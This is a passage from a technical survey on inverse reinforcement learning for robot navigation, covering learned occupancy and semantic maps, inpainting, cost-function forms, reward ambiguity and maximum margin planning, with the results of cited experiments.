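| Distance to cell centre | $\delta$ | Change in log-odds | Probability from this beam alone |
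|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4 | −2.6 | −5.2 | 0.005 |
| 3.4 | −0.6 | −1.2 | 0.23 |
| 4.4 | 0.4 | +0.8 | 0.69 |
| 5.4 | 1.4 | none | 0.5 |

A hit can add at most $\psi_k \epsilon = 1$ to the evidence for an obstacle, while a beam that travels several cells past it subtracts much more. If one beam passes through a clump of grass and continues for another 2.6 cells, it cancels at least five hits on that clump. This may suit a heavy vehicle in grass, but the same rule would erase a wire fence from the map. Wang and colleagues note that a small neural network can replace the product $\psi_k \delta$, which would allow functions of other shapes.

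Training adjusts $\psi$ by sending gradients back through the planner, so it needs no labeled maps. In one variant, Wang and colleagues fixed the costs at 1 for a free move and 100 for a blocked one and trained only the sensor model. The robot then reached its goal without a collision in 99.7% of test runs on 16-by-16 maps and in all runs on 100-by-100 maps. The expert's controls were evidently enough to train a usable sensor model.

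### Several classes in one cell

An occupancy map has the weakness that stopped the vehicle near Pittsburgh, since tall grass and a rock can have the same probability. Wang and colleagues extended their map to several classes in *Learning Navigation Costs from Demonstration with Semantic Observations* (2020) and developed it further in *Inverse reinforcement learning for autonomous navigation via differentiable semantic mapping and planning* (2020). Each lidar point now comes with a vector $y$ of class scores, for example from a network that labels camera images. Class 0 means free, and every cell stores one log-odds value per class, measured against free:

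$$h^k_{t,j} = \log \frac{P(m_j = k \mid x_{1:t}, P_{1:t})}{P(m_j = 0 \mid x_{1:t}, P_{1:t})},$$

where $P_{1:t}$ inside the brackets stands for the labelled point clouds so far. The update has the same form as before and sums over all points in the scan. The softmax function, $e^{h^k} / \sum_{k'} e^{h^{k'}}$, turns the values back into probabilities.

If a cell has log-odds, relative to free, of 2 for grass and 1 for rock, the probabilities are 0.67 for grass, 0.24 for rock and 0.09 for free. A binary map would store only the 0.91 probability that the cell is occupied. Keeping the classes separate lets the cost function assign a low cost to grass and a high cost to rock.

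The inverse sensor model becomes $g_j = \Psi \bar{y}\, \delta$, where $\bar{y}$ is the score vector with a zero added for the free class and $\Psi$ is a learnable matrix. The first semantic version allowed only a diagonal matrix, so a score for sidewalk could change only the log-odds of sidewalk. The later version uses a full matrix, so training can account for labels that the image network tends to confuse. Wang and colleagues also found that recording each label only in the cell where the beam ended, and not along the ray, did not reduce performance.

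### Tests in a grid world and a driving simulator

Wang and colleagues tested the semantic map on random grids containing walls, lava and lawn. The expert's cost for entering a cell was 1 if the cell was empty, 0.5 for lawn, 10 for lava and 100 for a wall. The expert was a shortest-path algorithm that had the true map, whereas the robot's lidar reached only three cells. They used 10,000 maps for training and 1,000 for testing. A run counted as a success if the robot reached the goal within twice the expert's number of steps.

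The comparison method was DeepMaxEnt, the neural network Wulfmeier and colleagues built in 2016. It computes costs from lidar features without accumulating a map over time. On 16-by-16 grids, it succeeded in 85.5% of runs, compared with 93.0% for the semantic map.

The second test used CARLA, a simulator of city driving. The car had a lidar with a 20-metre range and four cameras that labelled the scene with 13 classes, such as road, sidewalk and building. CARLA's own driving agent, which stayed on the road and in its lane, supplied 100 demonstrations per town. Wang and colleagues trained on three towns, validated on a fourth and tested on a fifth, which was larger and had different street layouts. They added a version of DeepMaxEnt that also received the number of lidar points per class in each cell. In the results below, MHD is the modified Hausdorff distance, which measures how far the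 robot's path lies from the expert's.

| Test | Method | Expert's moves predicted | Runs that succeeded | MHD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 64-by-64 grid | DeepMaxEnt | 92.5% | 86.3% | 2.305 |
| 64-by-64 grid | Semantic map | 95.2% | 95.6% | 1.097 |
| CARLA | DeepMaxEnt | 85.3% | 89% | 4.331 |
| CARLA | DeepMaxEnt with class labels | 82.6% | 87% | 4.752 |
| CARLA | Semantic map | 94.2% | 93% | 2.538 |

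The semantic map did best throughout, but the tests do not fully show why. In the grid world, DeepMaxEnt received point counts without class labels, so the comparison does not separate the benefit of labels from the benefit of memory. The CARLA test separates them better because one baseline had the labels but not the accumulated map. Adding labels made that baseline slightly worse, which Wang and colleagues attribute to overfitting on the extra inputs. Accumulation is therefore the most likely source of the improvement, though the methods also differ in how they model the expert and plan a path.

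With at most 100 test runs in CARLA, the gap between success rates of 93% and 89% is about four runs, which could easily be chance. The differences in predicted moves and in MHD are much larger and are better evidence that the map helps.

CARLA was also an easy setting for mapping. Wang and colleagues switched off other vehicles, pedestrians, changing traffic lights and weather, so nothing in the scene moved except the car. The simulator supplies the class labels, without the errors that an image network would make.

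### Filling in what the sensors missed

In all of these maps, a cell that no beam has reached stays at its prior. People do better, as when a driver who sees a trail disappear behind a bush expects it to continue on the other side. Inpainting trains a network to make such predictions. The robot cannot see behind the bush at time $t$, but a few seconds later it has driven past and recorded what is there. The network receives the map from time $t$ and learns to predict the map built from the whole run, which serves as the label.

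*Off-Road Navigation via Implicit Neural Representation of Terrain Traversability* (Jia, Li and How, 2025) makes such labels by combining all lidar scans within a fixed time before and after $t$. This is simple, but the result depends on the vehicle's speed. If that time is ten seconds, a vehicle moving at 2 metres per second adds views from at most 20 metres ahead, and a parked vehicle adds no new views.

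*TravSUITE* chooses the window by distance instead. Its map is a box around the vehicle, 100 metres on each side. For each time $t$, the algorithm finds the last moment when the box around the vehicle still overlaps the box from time $t$. It builds a map up to that moment, using a box three times as long on each side so that the old area still fits, then crops the map to the box from time $t$. It also discards cells that the sensors never observed from within 10 metres, because distant readings are unreliable. The training loss adds the error in the predicted map to the loss for learning the cost.

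These labels cover only ground close to where somebody drove. A gully that every driver avoided by 30 metres gets no labels, no matter how often it appears at the edge of a scan.

Triest and colleagues measured the effect on roughly four hours of recorded driving. About 80% of the frames came from one site, which they divided by location into a training set and one test set. The other test set came from a different site. They trained every version of the network on the same demonstrations and changed only the inpainting task. The numbers are the MHD between the planned path and the expert's, so lower is better.

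| What the network learned to fill in | First test set | Second test set |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1.77 | 1.54 |
| Shape of the terrain | 1.41 | 1.44 |
| General image features | 1.54 | 1.46 |
| Class scores | 1.49 | 1.42 |
| All three | 1.39 | 1.40 |

Inpainting reduced the distance by 21% on the first set and 9% on the second. Part of this may come from easier training rather than better knowledge of hidden ground. Without inpainting, a much smaller network scored 1.52 and 1.50, better than the large one. The full system beat this small network by 9% and 7%. Triest and colleagues conclude that demonstrations alone are too weak a signal to train a large network. They report a single figure for each setting, so it is hard to judge how much retraining would change the results.

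A good map also reduced the need for a learned cost. Triest and colleagues took a hand-designed cost formula from an earlier system, TerrainNet, tuned its coefficients on the demonstrations and applied it to the inpainted map. The tuned formula scored 1.46 on the first test set and 1.40 on the second, where it matched the learned cost.

Triest and colleagues also tested a version that used only the current frame. The error in the predicted terrain shape rose from 0.73 to 1.60 on the first set and from 0.52 to 1.63 on the second. The paths worsened much less, with MHD rising from 1.39 to 1.51 and from 1.40 to 1.45, presumably because most of the terrain that the network got wrong was not on any path worth considering. Some other groups have found that discarding old frames helps, and Triest and colleagues suggest that accumulating frames is useful when the vehicle's position estimate is reliable.

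### Where maps go wrong

The log-odds update assumes the robot's position is known. If the estimate is wrong, hits go into the wrong cells and passing beams erase real obstacles. A heading error of 2 degrees moves a return from 40 metres away by 1.4 metres, which is three or four cells in a grid with 0.4-metre cells. *Bayesian Learning of Occupancy Grids* (2019) drops the assumption that cells are independent but still assumes that position errors are small enough to ignore. It justifies this for slow vehicles with accurate odometry, but the assumption is harder to justify for fast off-road driving.

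Drift also affects the hindsight labels, because they combine scans from different times. If the vehicle returns to a place after a long loop, its position estimate may have shifted, so that the new scans do not line up with the old ones. Triest and colleagues leave return visits out of their labels, because using them would require perfect position estimates.

Repeated readings cause a different error. The update treats each reading as independent evidence, but a sensor that misjudges a patch of ground once will often misjudge it again from almost the same place. Correia Marques, Zhai and colleagues (2023), in *On the Overconfidence Problem in Semantic 3D Mapping*, give the example of an image network that assigns a class a probability of 0.51 in 50 nearby views. Each view adds only 0.04 to the log-odds, but together they add 2, so the map gives the class a probability of 0.88. A lidar that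 scans ten times a second collects 50 views while the robot waits in front of tall grass for five seconds.

Better confidence estimates for single images hardly improve the confidence estimates in the finished map. Correia Marques and colleagues corrected the confidence estimates of two image networks using 21 indoor scenes, then built maps of 100 others. For one of the networks, Segformer, the correction lowered the average gap between stated confidence and actual accuracy from 0.124 to 0.114 per pixel, but only from 0.451 to 0.450 in the finished map. When they tuned the correction on the map itself, the map's gap fell to 0.176, but the gap per pixel rose to 0.546 because the single-image estimates had to become far too cautious to make up for the repeated counting.

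A simpler remedy is to average the readings instead of adding them, which keeps the estimate at 0.51 after the 50 views. But averaging also prevents real evidence from accumulating. Three independent readings of 0.7 should give 0.93, whereas their average is still 0.7. *Robust Fusion for Bayesian Semantic Mapping* (2023) keeps the Bayesian update but gives each measurement less weight and accounts for the network's uncertainty, so that repeated views and overconfident outliers have less influence. TravSUITE merges the features in each cell with a moving average, which also keeps repeated views from adding up.

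Learning the sensor model from demonstrations can partly correct an overconfident map, because training can shrink $\psi$. But the same $\psi$ applies to every cell, whether it has two readings or two hundred.

Moving objects break the assumption that the map is static. Suppose a person stands on the trail for 50 scans, each giving an occupancy probability of 0.7, and then walks away. The cell's log-odds are then about 42. If every later scan gives 0.4, the cell returns to even odds after 105 scans, which takes more than ten seconds at ten scans a second. Capping the log-odds at 3.5 reduces this to nine scans.

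TravSUITE has an optional filter that counts, for each small volume of space, how often beams hit it and how often they pass through. It deletes a volume when passes make up more than three quarters of the total, so a volume with ten hits disappears after 31 passes. The filter cannot distinguish a person who has left from a thin branch that most beams miss, so it may delete both.

Inpainting adds a risk because the network fills hidden cells with whatever was common in training. Triest and colleagues had no traffic cones in their training data. In a later trial on the vehicle, the network assigned too low a cost to cones in the trail, and one version of the system planned a path through them.

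The training loss can also hide a rare danger in the data. Suppose the ground behind a crest drops by a metre in one recording out of ten and is level in the rest, with nothing visible to distinguish the cases. TravSUITE trains its terrain height predictions with a loss close to absolute error. With heights in metres and the paper's settings, the prediction that minimises this loss is a drop of about 2 centimetres. The planner would receive a map of nearly level ground that doesn't show the one-in-ten chance of a metre drop.

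## Choosing the form of the cost function

Each map cell holds several numbers, such as the height of the lidar returns and the probability of grass. The cost function turns these into a stage cost, and the engineer must choose how flexible to make the function. Two cost values, one for free cells and one for blocked cells, are enough to keep a robot from hitting walls. A weighted sum of terrain features explains far more of an expert's driving, and in off-road tests it performed nearly as well as the best neural network. A neural network needs more data, which is justified mainly when the relevant features are hard to write down, such as the centre of a road in an aerial photograph.

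### One price for free cells and one for blocked cells

The simplest cost that Wang and colleagues tested has two parameters, a small price $s$ and a large price $l$. A move costs $s$ if the cell the robot leaves and the cell it enters are both free, and $l$ if either is blocked. The robot knows only probabilities, so it needs the expected cost. Let $p$ be the occupancy probability of the cell it leaves and $p'$ that of the cell it enters. The map treats cells as independent, so both are free with probability $(1-p)(1-p')$, and

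$$c_t(x,u) = s\,(1-p)(1-p') + l\,\big[1-(1-p)(1-p')\big].$$

If the robot is certain that it stands on free ground, then $p = 0$ and the cost is $s + (l-s)\,p'$. With $s = 1$ and $l = 100$, entering a cell with an occupancy probability of 0.05 costs 5.95, and leaving it for a free cell costs the same. (The two-route example above counted only the cost of entering.) Crossing this cell therefore costs 9.9 more than crossing a free one, and the robot will take up to nine extra steps to avoid it.

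The formula printed in the 2020 paper has the occupancy probability where the probability of free space belongs. It therefore assigns a cost of 99.75 to a move between two cells that are each 95% likely to be free, and 10.65 if each is 95% likely to be blocked. These costs should be swapped. The paper's good results do not show which version the code used, because the sensor model was learned too. With a prior of 0.5, training could have compensated by reversing the sign of $\psi$, so that the map stored the probability of free space. Using the printed formula with an ordinary occupancy map will make the robot favor moves through blocked cells.

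Only the ratio of $l$ to $s$ affects which path has the lowest cost, so this form can express only how long a detour the robot should take to avoid a given risk of collision. A few well-chosen demonstrations can narrow down this ratio, and the result is easy to interpret. But the form cannot assign a lower cost to grass than to rock, or favour the middle of a trail. In the grid-world tests, it kept the robot away from obstacles but predicted the expert's moves poorly. Wang and colleagues explain that the form depends so heavily on obstacles that it has little capacity left to learn from demonstrations.

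### A weighted sum of features

A linear cost gives each feature $\phi_i$ of a cell $j$ a weight:

$$c(j) = b + \sum_i w_i\, \phi_i(j).$$

Triest and colleagues computed twelve features per cell from lidar. Several describe height, including the lowest, mean and highest points below an overhang limit, so that a branch well above the vehicle does not count as an obstacle. Others give the slope of the ground and the height of objects above it. Four more describe how the points are spread out. Points on a wire lie along a line, points on a wall lie in a plane, and points in a bush scatter in all directions. The last feature records whether the cell has no points.

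They trained linear costs and convolutional networks on the same hour of driving and tested them on 15 minutes of separate driving. For each type, they averaged the costs of sixteen trained copies and repeated the experiment with three random seeds. Two of the variants pass their output through a sigmoid, which maps any number into a fixed range. The figures are distances from the expert's path, so lower is better.

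| Cost function | MHD |
|---|---|
| Hand-written occupancy cost | 3.220 ± 0.027 |
| Linear | 1.847 ± 0.033 |
| Linear with sigmoid | 1.955 ± 0.046 |
| Network | 1.973 ± 0.022 |
| Network with sigmoid | 1.794 ± 0.033 |

The best network reduced the distance by 1.43 compared with the occupancy cost, and the linear cost reduced it by 1.37, or 96% as much. Without the sigmoid, the network did worse than the linear cost. Triest and colleagues call the best network's advantage small but statistically significant. However, the ± values cover only variation between seeds, and another 15 minutes of driving could easily change a difference of 0.05.

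The occupancy cost is a weak baseline because it uses little besides height and was not fitted to the demonstrations. The large first improvement therefore reflects both learning and about eleven extra features. The tuned formula in TravSUITE helps separate these two effects, because only its coefficients came from demonstrations, and it did almost as well as the learned cost. A sensible formula with fitted coefficients seems to capture most of what can be learned about local terrain from expert driving.

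Linear costs fail when the effect of one feature depends on another. Suppose the features are "tall" and "scattered", each 0 or 1. Bare ground should cost 1, a wall (tall, not scattered) 100, and tall grass (tall and scattered) 2. These three values require $b = 1$, a weight of 99 for "tall" and a weight of −98 for "scattered". Short grass, which is scattered but not tall, then costs −97. A planner would keep the robot circling on short grass because each step lowers the total cost. An engineer who notices the problem can fix it by adding a third feature that equals 1 only for cells that are tall and not scattered.

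A linear cost needs little data because it has few weights. It is also fairly easy to interpret, but an engineer should check the costs of typical cells as well as the individual weights, because large weights can nearly cancel. For example, a weight of 99 on "tall" and a weight of −98 on another feature together add little to the cost of a cell that has both features.

### A convolutional network over the map

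A convolutional network computes a cell's cost from the cell and its surroundings, applying the same weights everywhere on the map. It can learn that the combination of tall and scattered indicates grass. It can also compute how far a cell is from the nearest obstacle, which a linear cost can use only if someone supplies it as a feature. The network that Wang and colleagues use for their semantic map shrinks the map twice and then enlarges it again, so that the cost reflects both fine detail and the wider surroundings. Its last layer replaces negative outputs with zero, which prevents negative costs like the −97 above.

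*Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Ground Navigation* (Song, 2019) shows where this flexibility helps. A person drew paths in four styles on aerial images of Vaihingen, a town in Germany. "Safe" paths stayed on paved ground and "fast" ones cut across vegetation, and either kind could keep to the centre of the open space or stay near its edge. Song compared a linear cost, which received the true class of every pixel (such as paved, building or tree), with three networks that received only the image. One was DeepMaxEnt, and Song designed the other two, MU-Net and MRNet, to combine several image resolutions.

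| Style | Linear, true labels | DeepMaxEnt | MU-Net | MRNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe, centre | 3.844 | 3.407 | 2.512 | 1.783 |
| Safe, edge | 2.994 | 4.064 | 2.855 | 2.960 |
| Fast, centre | 3.350 | 7.055 | 3.822 | 2.694 |
| Fast, edge | 3.644 | 5.812 | 5.821 | 4.616 |

The thesis states that MRNet beat the linear cost on every dataset, but its own figures (again MHD) show that the linear cost did better for fast driving along edges. This is plausible because a cost based only on class is the same for every paved cell, so the cheapest path takes the shortest line and cuts the corners, much as an edge-hugging driver does. MRNet gained most on driving in the middle of the road, which the class labels don't mark. Song also tried giving the linear cost the distance to the nearest cell of each class, but found no set of features that beat the network on all datasets, and left those results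 out. The linear cost also used correct class labels, an advantage it would lose on a real robot, since a classifier for these images was right only 88.5% of the time.

The choice of inputs mattered as much as the choice of function. In the CARLA simulator, where the expert kept to one side of the road, the same DeepMaxEnt network scored 1.792 with colour images and 2.690 with lidar (lower is better). A painted centre line has no height, so it could not be detected from the lidar heights, whatever function was used.

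Neural networks need more data than linear costs. A linear cost over twelve features has thirteen parameters, while a single 3-by-3 convolutional layer that turns twelve features into 32 has 3,456 weights. In the safe, centre style, Song trained MRNet on 118 images and got an MHD of 3.336, not far below the linear cost's 3.844. With 960 images, made by flipping and rotating the originals, the MHD fell to 1.968. Training on only 118 images from the flipped and rotated set gave 2.759, which Song attributes to the removal of accidental cues, such as shadows that always fall the same way.

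An engineer can see from a network's costmap that a patch of terrain has a high cost, but can't easily tell why. Networks can also assign wrong costs with high confidence to terrain that is rare in the demonstrations. Triest and colleagues found that networks trained on the same data can learn meaningfully different costs, and they used these differences to give a planner some warning of uncertainty. The costs from their sixteen networks differed on slopes and grass, while those from their linear functions hardly differed.

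Some designs lie between a linear cost and a network. In a doctoral thesis on automated driving, Rosbach uses a deep network to predict the weights of a reward function for the current situation. Engineers can still read the weight of each feature at a given moment, but not why the weights change.

### Features from pretrained vision models

A network trained only on demonstrations has to learn both how to recognize grass and what cost to assign it from the same few hours of driving. A vision model pretrained on a large collection of images can handle the recognition. DINOv2, for example, was trained without human labels and turns each patch of an image into a list of numbers. Patches that look alike tend to get similar lists, so the cost function only has to map these lists to costs.

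*SALON* (2024) uses DINOv2 in this way on an all-terrain vehicle and on recorded data from two other robots, including the four-legged ANYmal. It summarises the features by grouping them into clusters. The clusters for ANYmal came from the off-road site where the all-terrain vehicle drove, which suggests that such features transfer between robots better than the costs do. The vehicle's costs come from measurements of how rough the ride was, and ANYmal's from how far its actual speed fell short of the commanded speed, rather than from an expert. A robot would have to hit a tree to learn its cost this way, so the system separately adds high costs for objects such as trees, walls and cars.

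Expert demonstrations could supply costs for the same features, for example by showing that experts steer around trees. The vision model reduces the driving data needed to recognise terrain, but it adds no evidence about what the expert prefers. A cost function built on its features is also the hardest of these forms to interpret. The base-sized DINOv2 model gives 768 unnamed numbers per patch, so even the weights of a linear cost over them mean nothing to an engineer.

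### What explains driving on roads

On a highway, the surface is nearly uniform, and most of the cost comes from speed, comfort and other vehicles. In a 2020 conference paper, Naumann and three colleagues examined which cost functions can explain and reproduce human highway driving. Huang, Wu and Lv (2020), in *Driving Behavior Modeling using Naturalistic Human Driving Data with Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, fitted a linear cost to traffic recorded on US Highway 101. They chose a linear form so they could read each driver's preferences from the weights.

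Their features are speed, forward and sideways acceleration, jerk (the rate at which acceleration changes), the risk from the vehicles in front and behind, collisions, and the braking that the driver forces on others. The front risk is $e^{-h}$, where $h$ is the time in seconds the car would take to reach the current position of the vehicle ahead. This risk is 0.37 at one second and 0.05 at three, so it matters mainly at close range. For each scene, they generated about 30 possible five-second trajectories, with different speeds and lanes, and fitted the weights to make the driver's own trajectory probable. They set the collision weight by hand, because this gave more accurate predictions than learning it from the recorded driving, which contains little information about how strongly drivers want to avoid a crash.

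The test covered 100 vehicles. The error is the distance between the vehicle's actual position after five seconds and the closest of the three most probable predictions.

| Model | Error in metres |
|---|---|
| Separate weights for each driver | 2.066 |
| The same, without the braking forced on others | 2.199 |
| One set of weights for all drivers | 2.681 |
| The same, without the braking forced on others | 3.410 |
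| Standard hand-written traffic models | 4.504 |
| Constant speed | 4.986 |

The learned costs have an advantage because they get three attempts, while the last two models make only one prediction each. The lead of the separate weights is also uncertain. Huang and colleagues cut 50 five-second clips from each driver's 50 to 70 seconds on camera, so the clips must overlap, and then split them at random into training and test sets. A test clip therefore often includes seconds of driving that also appear in the training clips.

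Partial observability also affects these figures. Scoring a trajectory requires the future movements of the surrounding cars, and the main test used recordings of them. When Huang and colleagues replaced the recordings with forecasts, the error rose from 2.066 to 2.316 metres for separate weights, but only from 2.681 to 2.722 metres for shared weights. The separate weights depended more on the risk features, which are only as accurate as the forecast.

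The most useful finding is that removing the braking feature raised the error of the shared cost by 27%, which suggests that drivers avoid inconveniencing others even when they face no danger themselves. *Courteous Autonomous Cars* (2018) came to a similar conclusion on another highway, Interstate 80. It fitted linear costs to 100 lane changes and tested them on 53 more, and the costs reproduced human driving better when they included a courtesy feature.

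Drivers also differ from one another. Sun, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Expressing Diverse Human Driving Behavior with Probabilistic Rewards and Online Inference*, argue that no single cost function can describe a mixed group, so they learn a probability distribution over cost functions. Averaging a cautious driver and a hurried one can produce a cost function that suits neither, so an engineer training a robot may prefer to collect demonstrations in one deliberate style.

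As in off-road driving, fitting the weights to data mattered more than the refinements. In *Conditional Predictive Behavior Planning with Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Human-like Autonomous Driving* (2022), the planner chose clearly more human-like plans with learned weights than with expert-tuned ones, while two methods of learning the weights performed almost equally well.

### Walking among people

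A robot on a pavement has to account for where people are going as well as where they are. Suppose one person walks beside the robot, a metre away and at the same speed, while another approaches head-on from six metres away, with a closing speed of 2 metres per second. A cost function based on distance assigns a higher cost to being near the companion, even though the companion is on a parallel course and the other person will reach the robot in three seconds.

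In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning of Pedestrian–robot Coordination*, Gonon and Billard (2023) use a feature that anticipates collisions, in line with earlier experiments on pedestrian behavior. They learn its role in the cost function from public recordings of crowds, assuming that each recorded path was locally optimal. The resulting costs predicted how people moved in test recordings better than a recent method did.

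An ordinary costmap cannot represent costs that depend on time or speed, because it stores only one number per cell. This matters in off-road driving, where a rut may be harmless at walking pace but damaging at 10 metres per second. Triest and colleagues name speed-dependent costs as an important extension of their work. However, each dimension added to the costmap multiplies the number of situations the demonstrations must cover.

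### Costs that behaviour cannot tell apart

The previous sections showed that an expert can make the same choice because of what she believes about hidden ground or because she fears a collision. Even with a fully visible map and unlimited demonstrations, different cost functions can produce identical behaviour.

One reason is that multiplying every stage cost and the temperature $\alpha$ by 10 leaves the Boltzmann policy unchanged. The policy depends only on $Q/\alpha$, and the cost-to-go $Q$ grows by the same factor as the stage costs. At the fork in the first section, costs of 1 for trail and 1.5 for grass with $\alpha = 1$ give the grass route a probability of 0.95, and so do costs of 10 and 15 with $\alpha = 10$.

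Setting $\alpha$ to 1 fixes the scale, but the size of the learned costs then depends on how consistent the expert was. Suppose a second expert has the same preferences but takes the grass route only three times out of four. With the same ratio between the two costs, the best fit is 0.37 for trail and 0.55 for grass. The lowest-cost paths are the same for both experts, so the difference in size doesn't matter until an engineer adds a term of fixed size. A penalty of 5 for a sharp turn equals the cost of five trail steps under the first expert's costs and nearly fourteen under the second's.

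The planner of Triest and colleagues already contains such a term. It minimises the terrain cost along a trajectory plus $\kappa$ times the distance from the trajectory's end to the goal, which sets a scale for the learned costs. They used $\kappa = 20$ in training and 10 on the vehicle, which by itself doubles the weight of terrain relative to progress. They also used longer time steps and lower speeds on the vehicle, which change how much cost accumulates per metre, so the overall balance probably differed from the balance in training.

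The other ambiguity comes from adding differences of a potential. Assign any number $\Phi(x)$ to each state and define

$$c'(x,u) = c(x,u) + \Phi(f(x,u)) - \Phi(x).$$

Along a path from $x_0$ to $x_T$, each intermediate value of $\Phi$ appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so

$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} c'(x_t,u_t) = \sum_{t=0}^{T-1} c(x_t,u_t) + \Phi(x_T) - \Phi(x_0).$$

The cost of every path between the same two points changes by the same amount, so the best path remains the best. The Boltzmann policy does not change either, because the cost-to-go of every control available in a state shifts equally. Suppose $\Phi$ is half the height of the ground in metres. Climbing adds 0.5 per metre to the cost and descending subtracts 0.5. A route over a hill and a level route between the same start and goal change in cost by the same total, so no demonstration can show whether the expert's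 cost included this term.

A costmap with a single cost for entering each cell avoids this problem. $c'$ fits that form only if $\Phi$ is equal in all the neighbours of each cell. On a grid with eight neighbours per cell, any two adjacent cells share a neighbour, so $\Phi$ must be the same everywhere and adds nothing. The ambiguity returns when the cost also depends on the control or the direction of travel, as in the network of Wang and colleagues.

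Such a term is harmless in a new environment as long as the planner compares complete paths to one goal. Replanning does not change this, because each plan uses one fixed cost. The term causes problems when the planner compares paths with different ends, either because it looks only a few seconds ahead or because it is choosing between two goals. $\Phi(x_T)$ then differs between the candidates, and in the height example the robot drifts downhill needlessly. Changing the vehicle can also cause problems. If the function assigns "full throttle" a cost that includes the change in $\Phi$ on dry ground, the terms no longer cancel for a vehicle that slips or covers twice the distance.

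A more common problem is that two features always occur together in the training data. Suppose every steep cell at the training site is gravel and all the gravel is steep. If bare level ground costs 1 and the expert's driving implies a cost of 6 for steep gravel, the extra 5 could be 4 for slope and 1 for gravel, or the reverse. Both splits explain the demonstrations equally well. At a new site with a level gravel track, the gravel would cost 2 per step under the first split and 5 under the second. A robot offered a paved route three times as long would therefore take the gravel under the first and the pavement under the second. A penalty on large weights would split the 5 evenly, but only as a convention. Demonstrations on level gravel, or on a steep slope without gravel, would provide evidence of how much each feature contributes.

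## Fitting the cost by planning inside the training loop

After choosing a form for the cost function, the engineer has to find parameters that make the planner produce paths like the expert's. The recordings don't contain the correct cost of any cell, so the training software can evaluate a cost function only by the paths it leads to. The software computes a costmap from the current parameters, runs a planner on it and compares the planned path with the expert's. It then lowers the cost of terrain that the expert used more than the planner did, and raises the cost of terrain that the planner used more. It repeats this over all the demonstrations until the planned paths stop getting closer to the expert's.

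Planning thousands of times makes training slow. *Maximum Margin Planning* (Ratliff, Bagnell and Zinkevich, 2006) compared the loop with two methods that train without a planner, using overhead laser scans from a helicopter. In the first, a classifier predicted the expert's next move from the local terrain and the direction of the goal. It was right 70 to 85% of the time, but paths built from its predictions matched the expert's badly. In the second, a regression learned from regions that a person had labeled as low, medium or high cost. This person knew the planner well and had already seen the costmap that the loop produced. The regression's map looked right, but its paths were much worse than the loop's. A planner adds up the costs of hundreds of cells, so small errors in their relative costs can change its route, and these totals aren't visible on the map.

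### Requiring the expert's path to win by a margin

Let $\mu_\tau(x,u)$ be the number of times that path $\tau$ takes control $u$ in state $x$. These counts are the path's visitations, and its total cost is

$$C(\tau) = \sum_{x,u} c(x,u)\, \mu_\tau(x,u).$$

Training could simply require the expert's path $\tau_E$ to cost no more than any other path, but a cost of zero everywhere would satisfy that. Ratliff and colleagues therefore require the expert's path to win by a score margin, which grows with how far the other path departs from it:

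$$C(\tau_E) \le C(\tau) - \ell(\tau) \quad \text{for every path } \tau.$$

The penalty $\ell(\tau)$ is a sum over the moves in $\tau$. In the simplest version, each move on the expert's path adds 0 and every other move adds 1. Ratliff and colleagues got somewhat better results when the value rose gradually with distance from the expert's path, so that a path one cell to the side did not need a much higher cost than the expert's.

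There are exponentially many paths, but the inequality holds for all of them if it holds for the one with the lowest right-hand side. To find that path, the software subtracts the penalty from the costmap and runs the ordinary planner on the result. The subtraction understates the cost of departing from the expert's path, so training continues until her path has the lowest cost even after the subtraction.

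For a linear cost with weights $w$, the quantity to minimise over $N$ demonstrations is

$$R(w) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \Big[ C_w(\tau_i) - \min_\tau \big( C_w(\tau) - \ell_i(\tau) \big) \Big] + \frac{\lambda}{2}\|w\|^2.$$

The bracket measures by how much the expert's path $\tau_i$ fails to win. The last term keeps the weights small, because multiplying all of them by a large number would otherwise turn any tiny lead into a sufficient margin. If $\phi(\tau)$ is the total of each feature along a path and $\tau_i^*$ is the path that the planner found, the gradient is

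$$\nabla R(w) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \big[\phi(\tau_i) - \phi(\tau_i^*)\big] + \lambda w.$$

If the expert's path crosses 20 gravel cells and the planner's crosses 5, the difference for gravel is 15, and a step against the gradient lowers the weight on gravel. The objective is convex, so every local minimum is global. The method converges to the best weights if the step sizes shrink in proportion to $1/t$, while a constant step size approaches them faster but may not reach them.

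The margin also changes the learned costs. In the two-route example, the expert's detour implied a collision cost $l$ of at least 301 if the hidden cell had a 0.01 probability of being blocked. If all four moves of the short route lie off her path, the simplest penalty adds a margin of 4, and $l$ must then be at least 701. The extra 400 comes from the margin, not from her preferences. Arora and Doshi note more generally that margin methods bias the learned reward.

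The penalty on large weights, however, favors a smaller $l$. Each unit of $l$ reduces the bracket by only 0.01, because the cell is rarely blocked. With $\lambda = 0.0001$, the two effects balance at $l = 100$, and the robot still takes the short route. Features with small values need large weights, which the penalty discourages, so engineers have to bring features to similar scales first.

A planner can learn from very few demonstrations when the features are good. In another experiment, Ratliff and colleagues sorted a satellite image into five colour classes and trained the planner on a single path. When that path followed the road, the planner learned to follow roads in a different part of the image. When it went through the woods, the planner learned to stay hidden among trees.

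### Multiplying costs instead of adding to them

*Learning to Search* (Ratliff, Silver and Bagnell, 2009) introduced LEARCH, which extends the method to nonlinear costs. LEARCH writes the cost as $c = e^{s(\phi)}$ and adjusts the function $s$. In each round, the planner runs on the costmap with the margin subtracted. LEARCH then labels the features of every cell on the planned path with +1 and those on the expert's path with −1, fits a regression to the labels, and adds a small multiple of the fitted function to $s$. The regression can be of any kind, from a linear function to a neural network.

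The exponential keeps costs positive, as A* requires. It also gives them a wider range, because equal steps in $s$ multiply the cost by equal factors. Ratliff and colleagues tested this with deliberately poor features, which were blurred copies of a greyscale satellite image. Even after 300 rounds, a linear cost was so nearly uniform that the planner took the shortest route. The exponential of a linear function reproduced the expert's behaviour on new terrain within six rounds.

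They then used LEARCH to prepare maps for Crusher, a six-wheeled off-road vehicle. A person drew example paths on satellite images, and the learned costmap covered about 60 square kilometres. Crusher drove two courses with both the learned map and a map engineers tuned by hand. The cost figures come from the vehicle's sensors as it drove.

| Course | Prior map | Distance driven | Total cost | Highest cost |
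|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Learned | 6.63 km | 11,108 | 23.6 |
| 1 | Hand-tuned | 6.49 km | 14,385 | 264.5 |
| 2 | Learned | 6.01 km | 17,942 | 100.2 |
| 2 | Hand-tuned | 5.81 km | 21,220 | 517.9 |
| 2 | None | 6.19 km | 26,693 | 224.9 |

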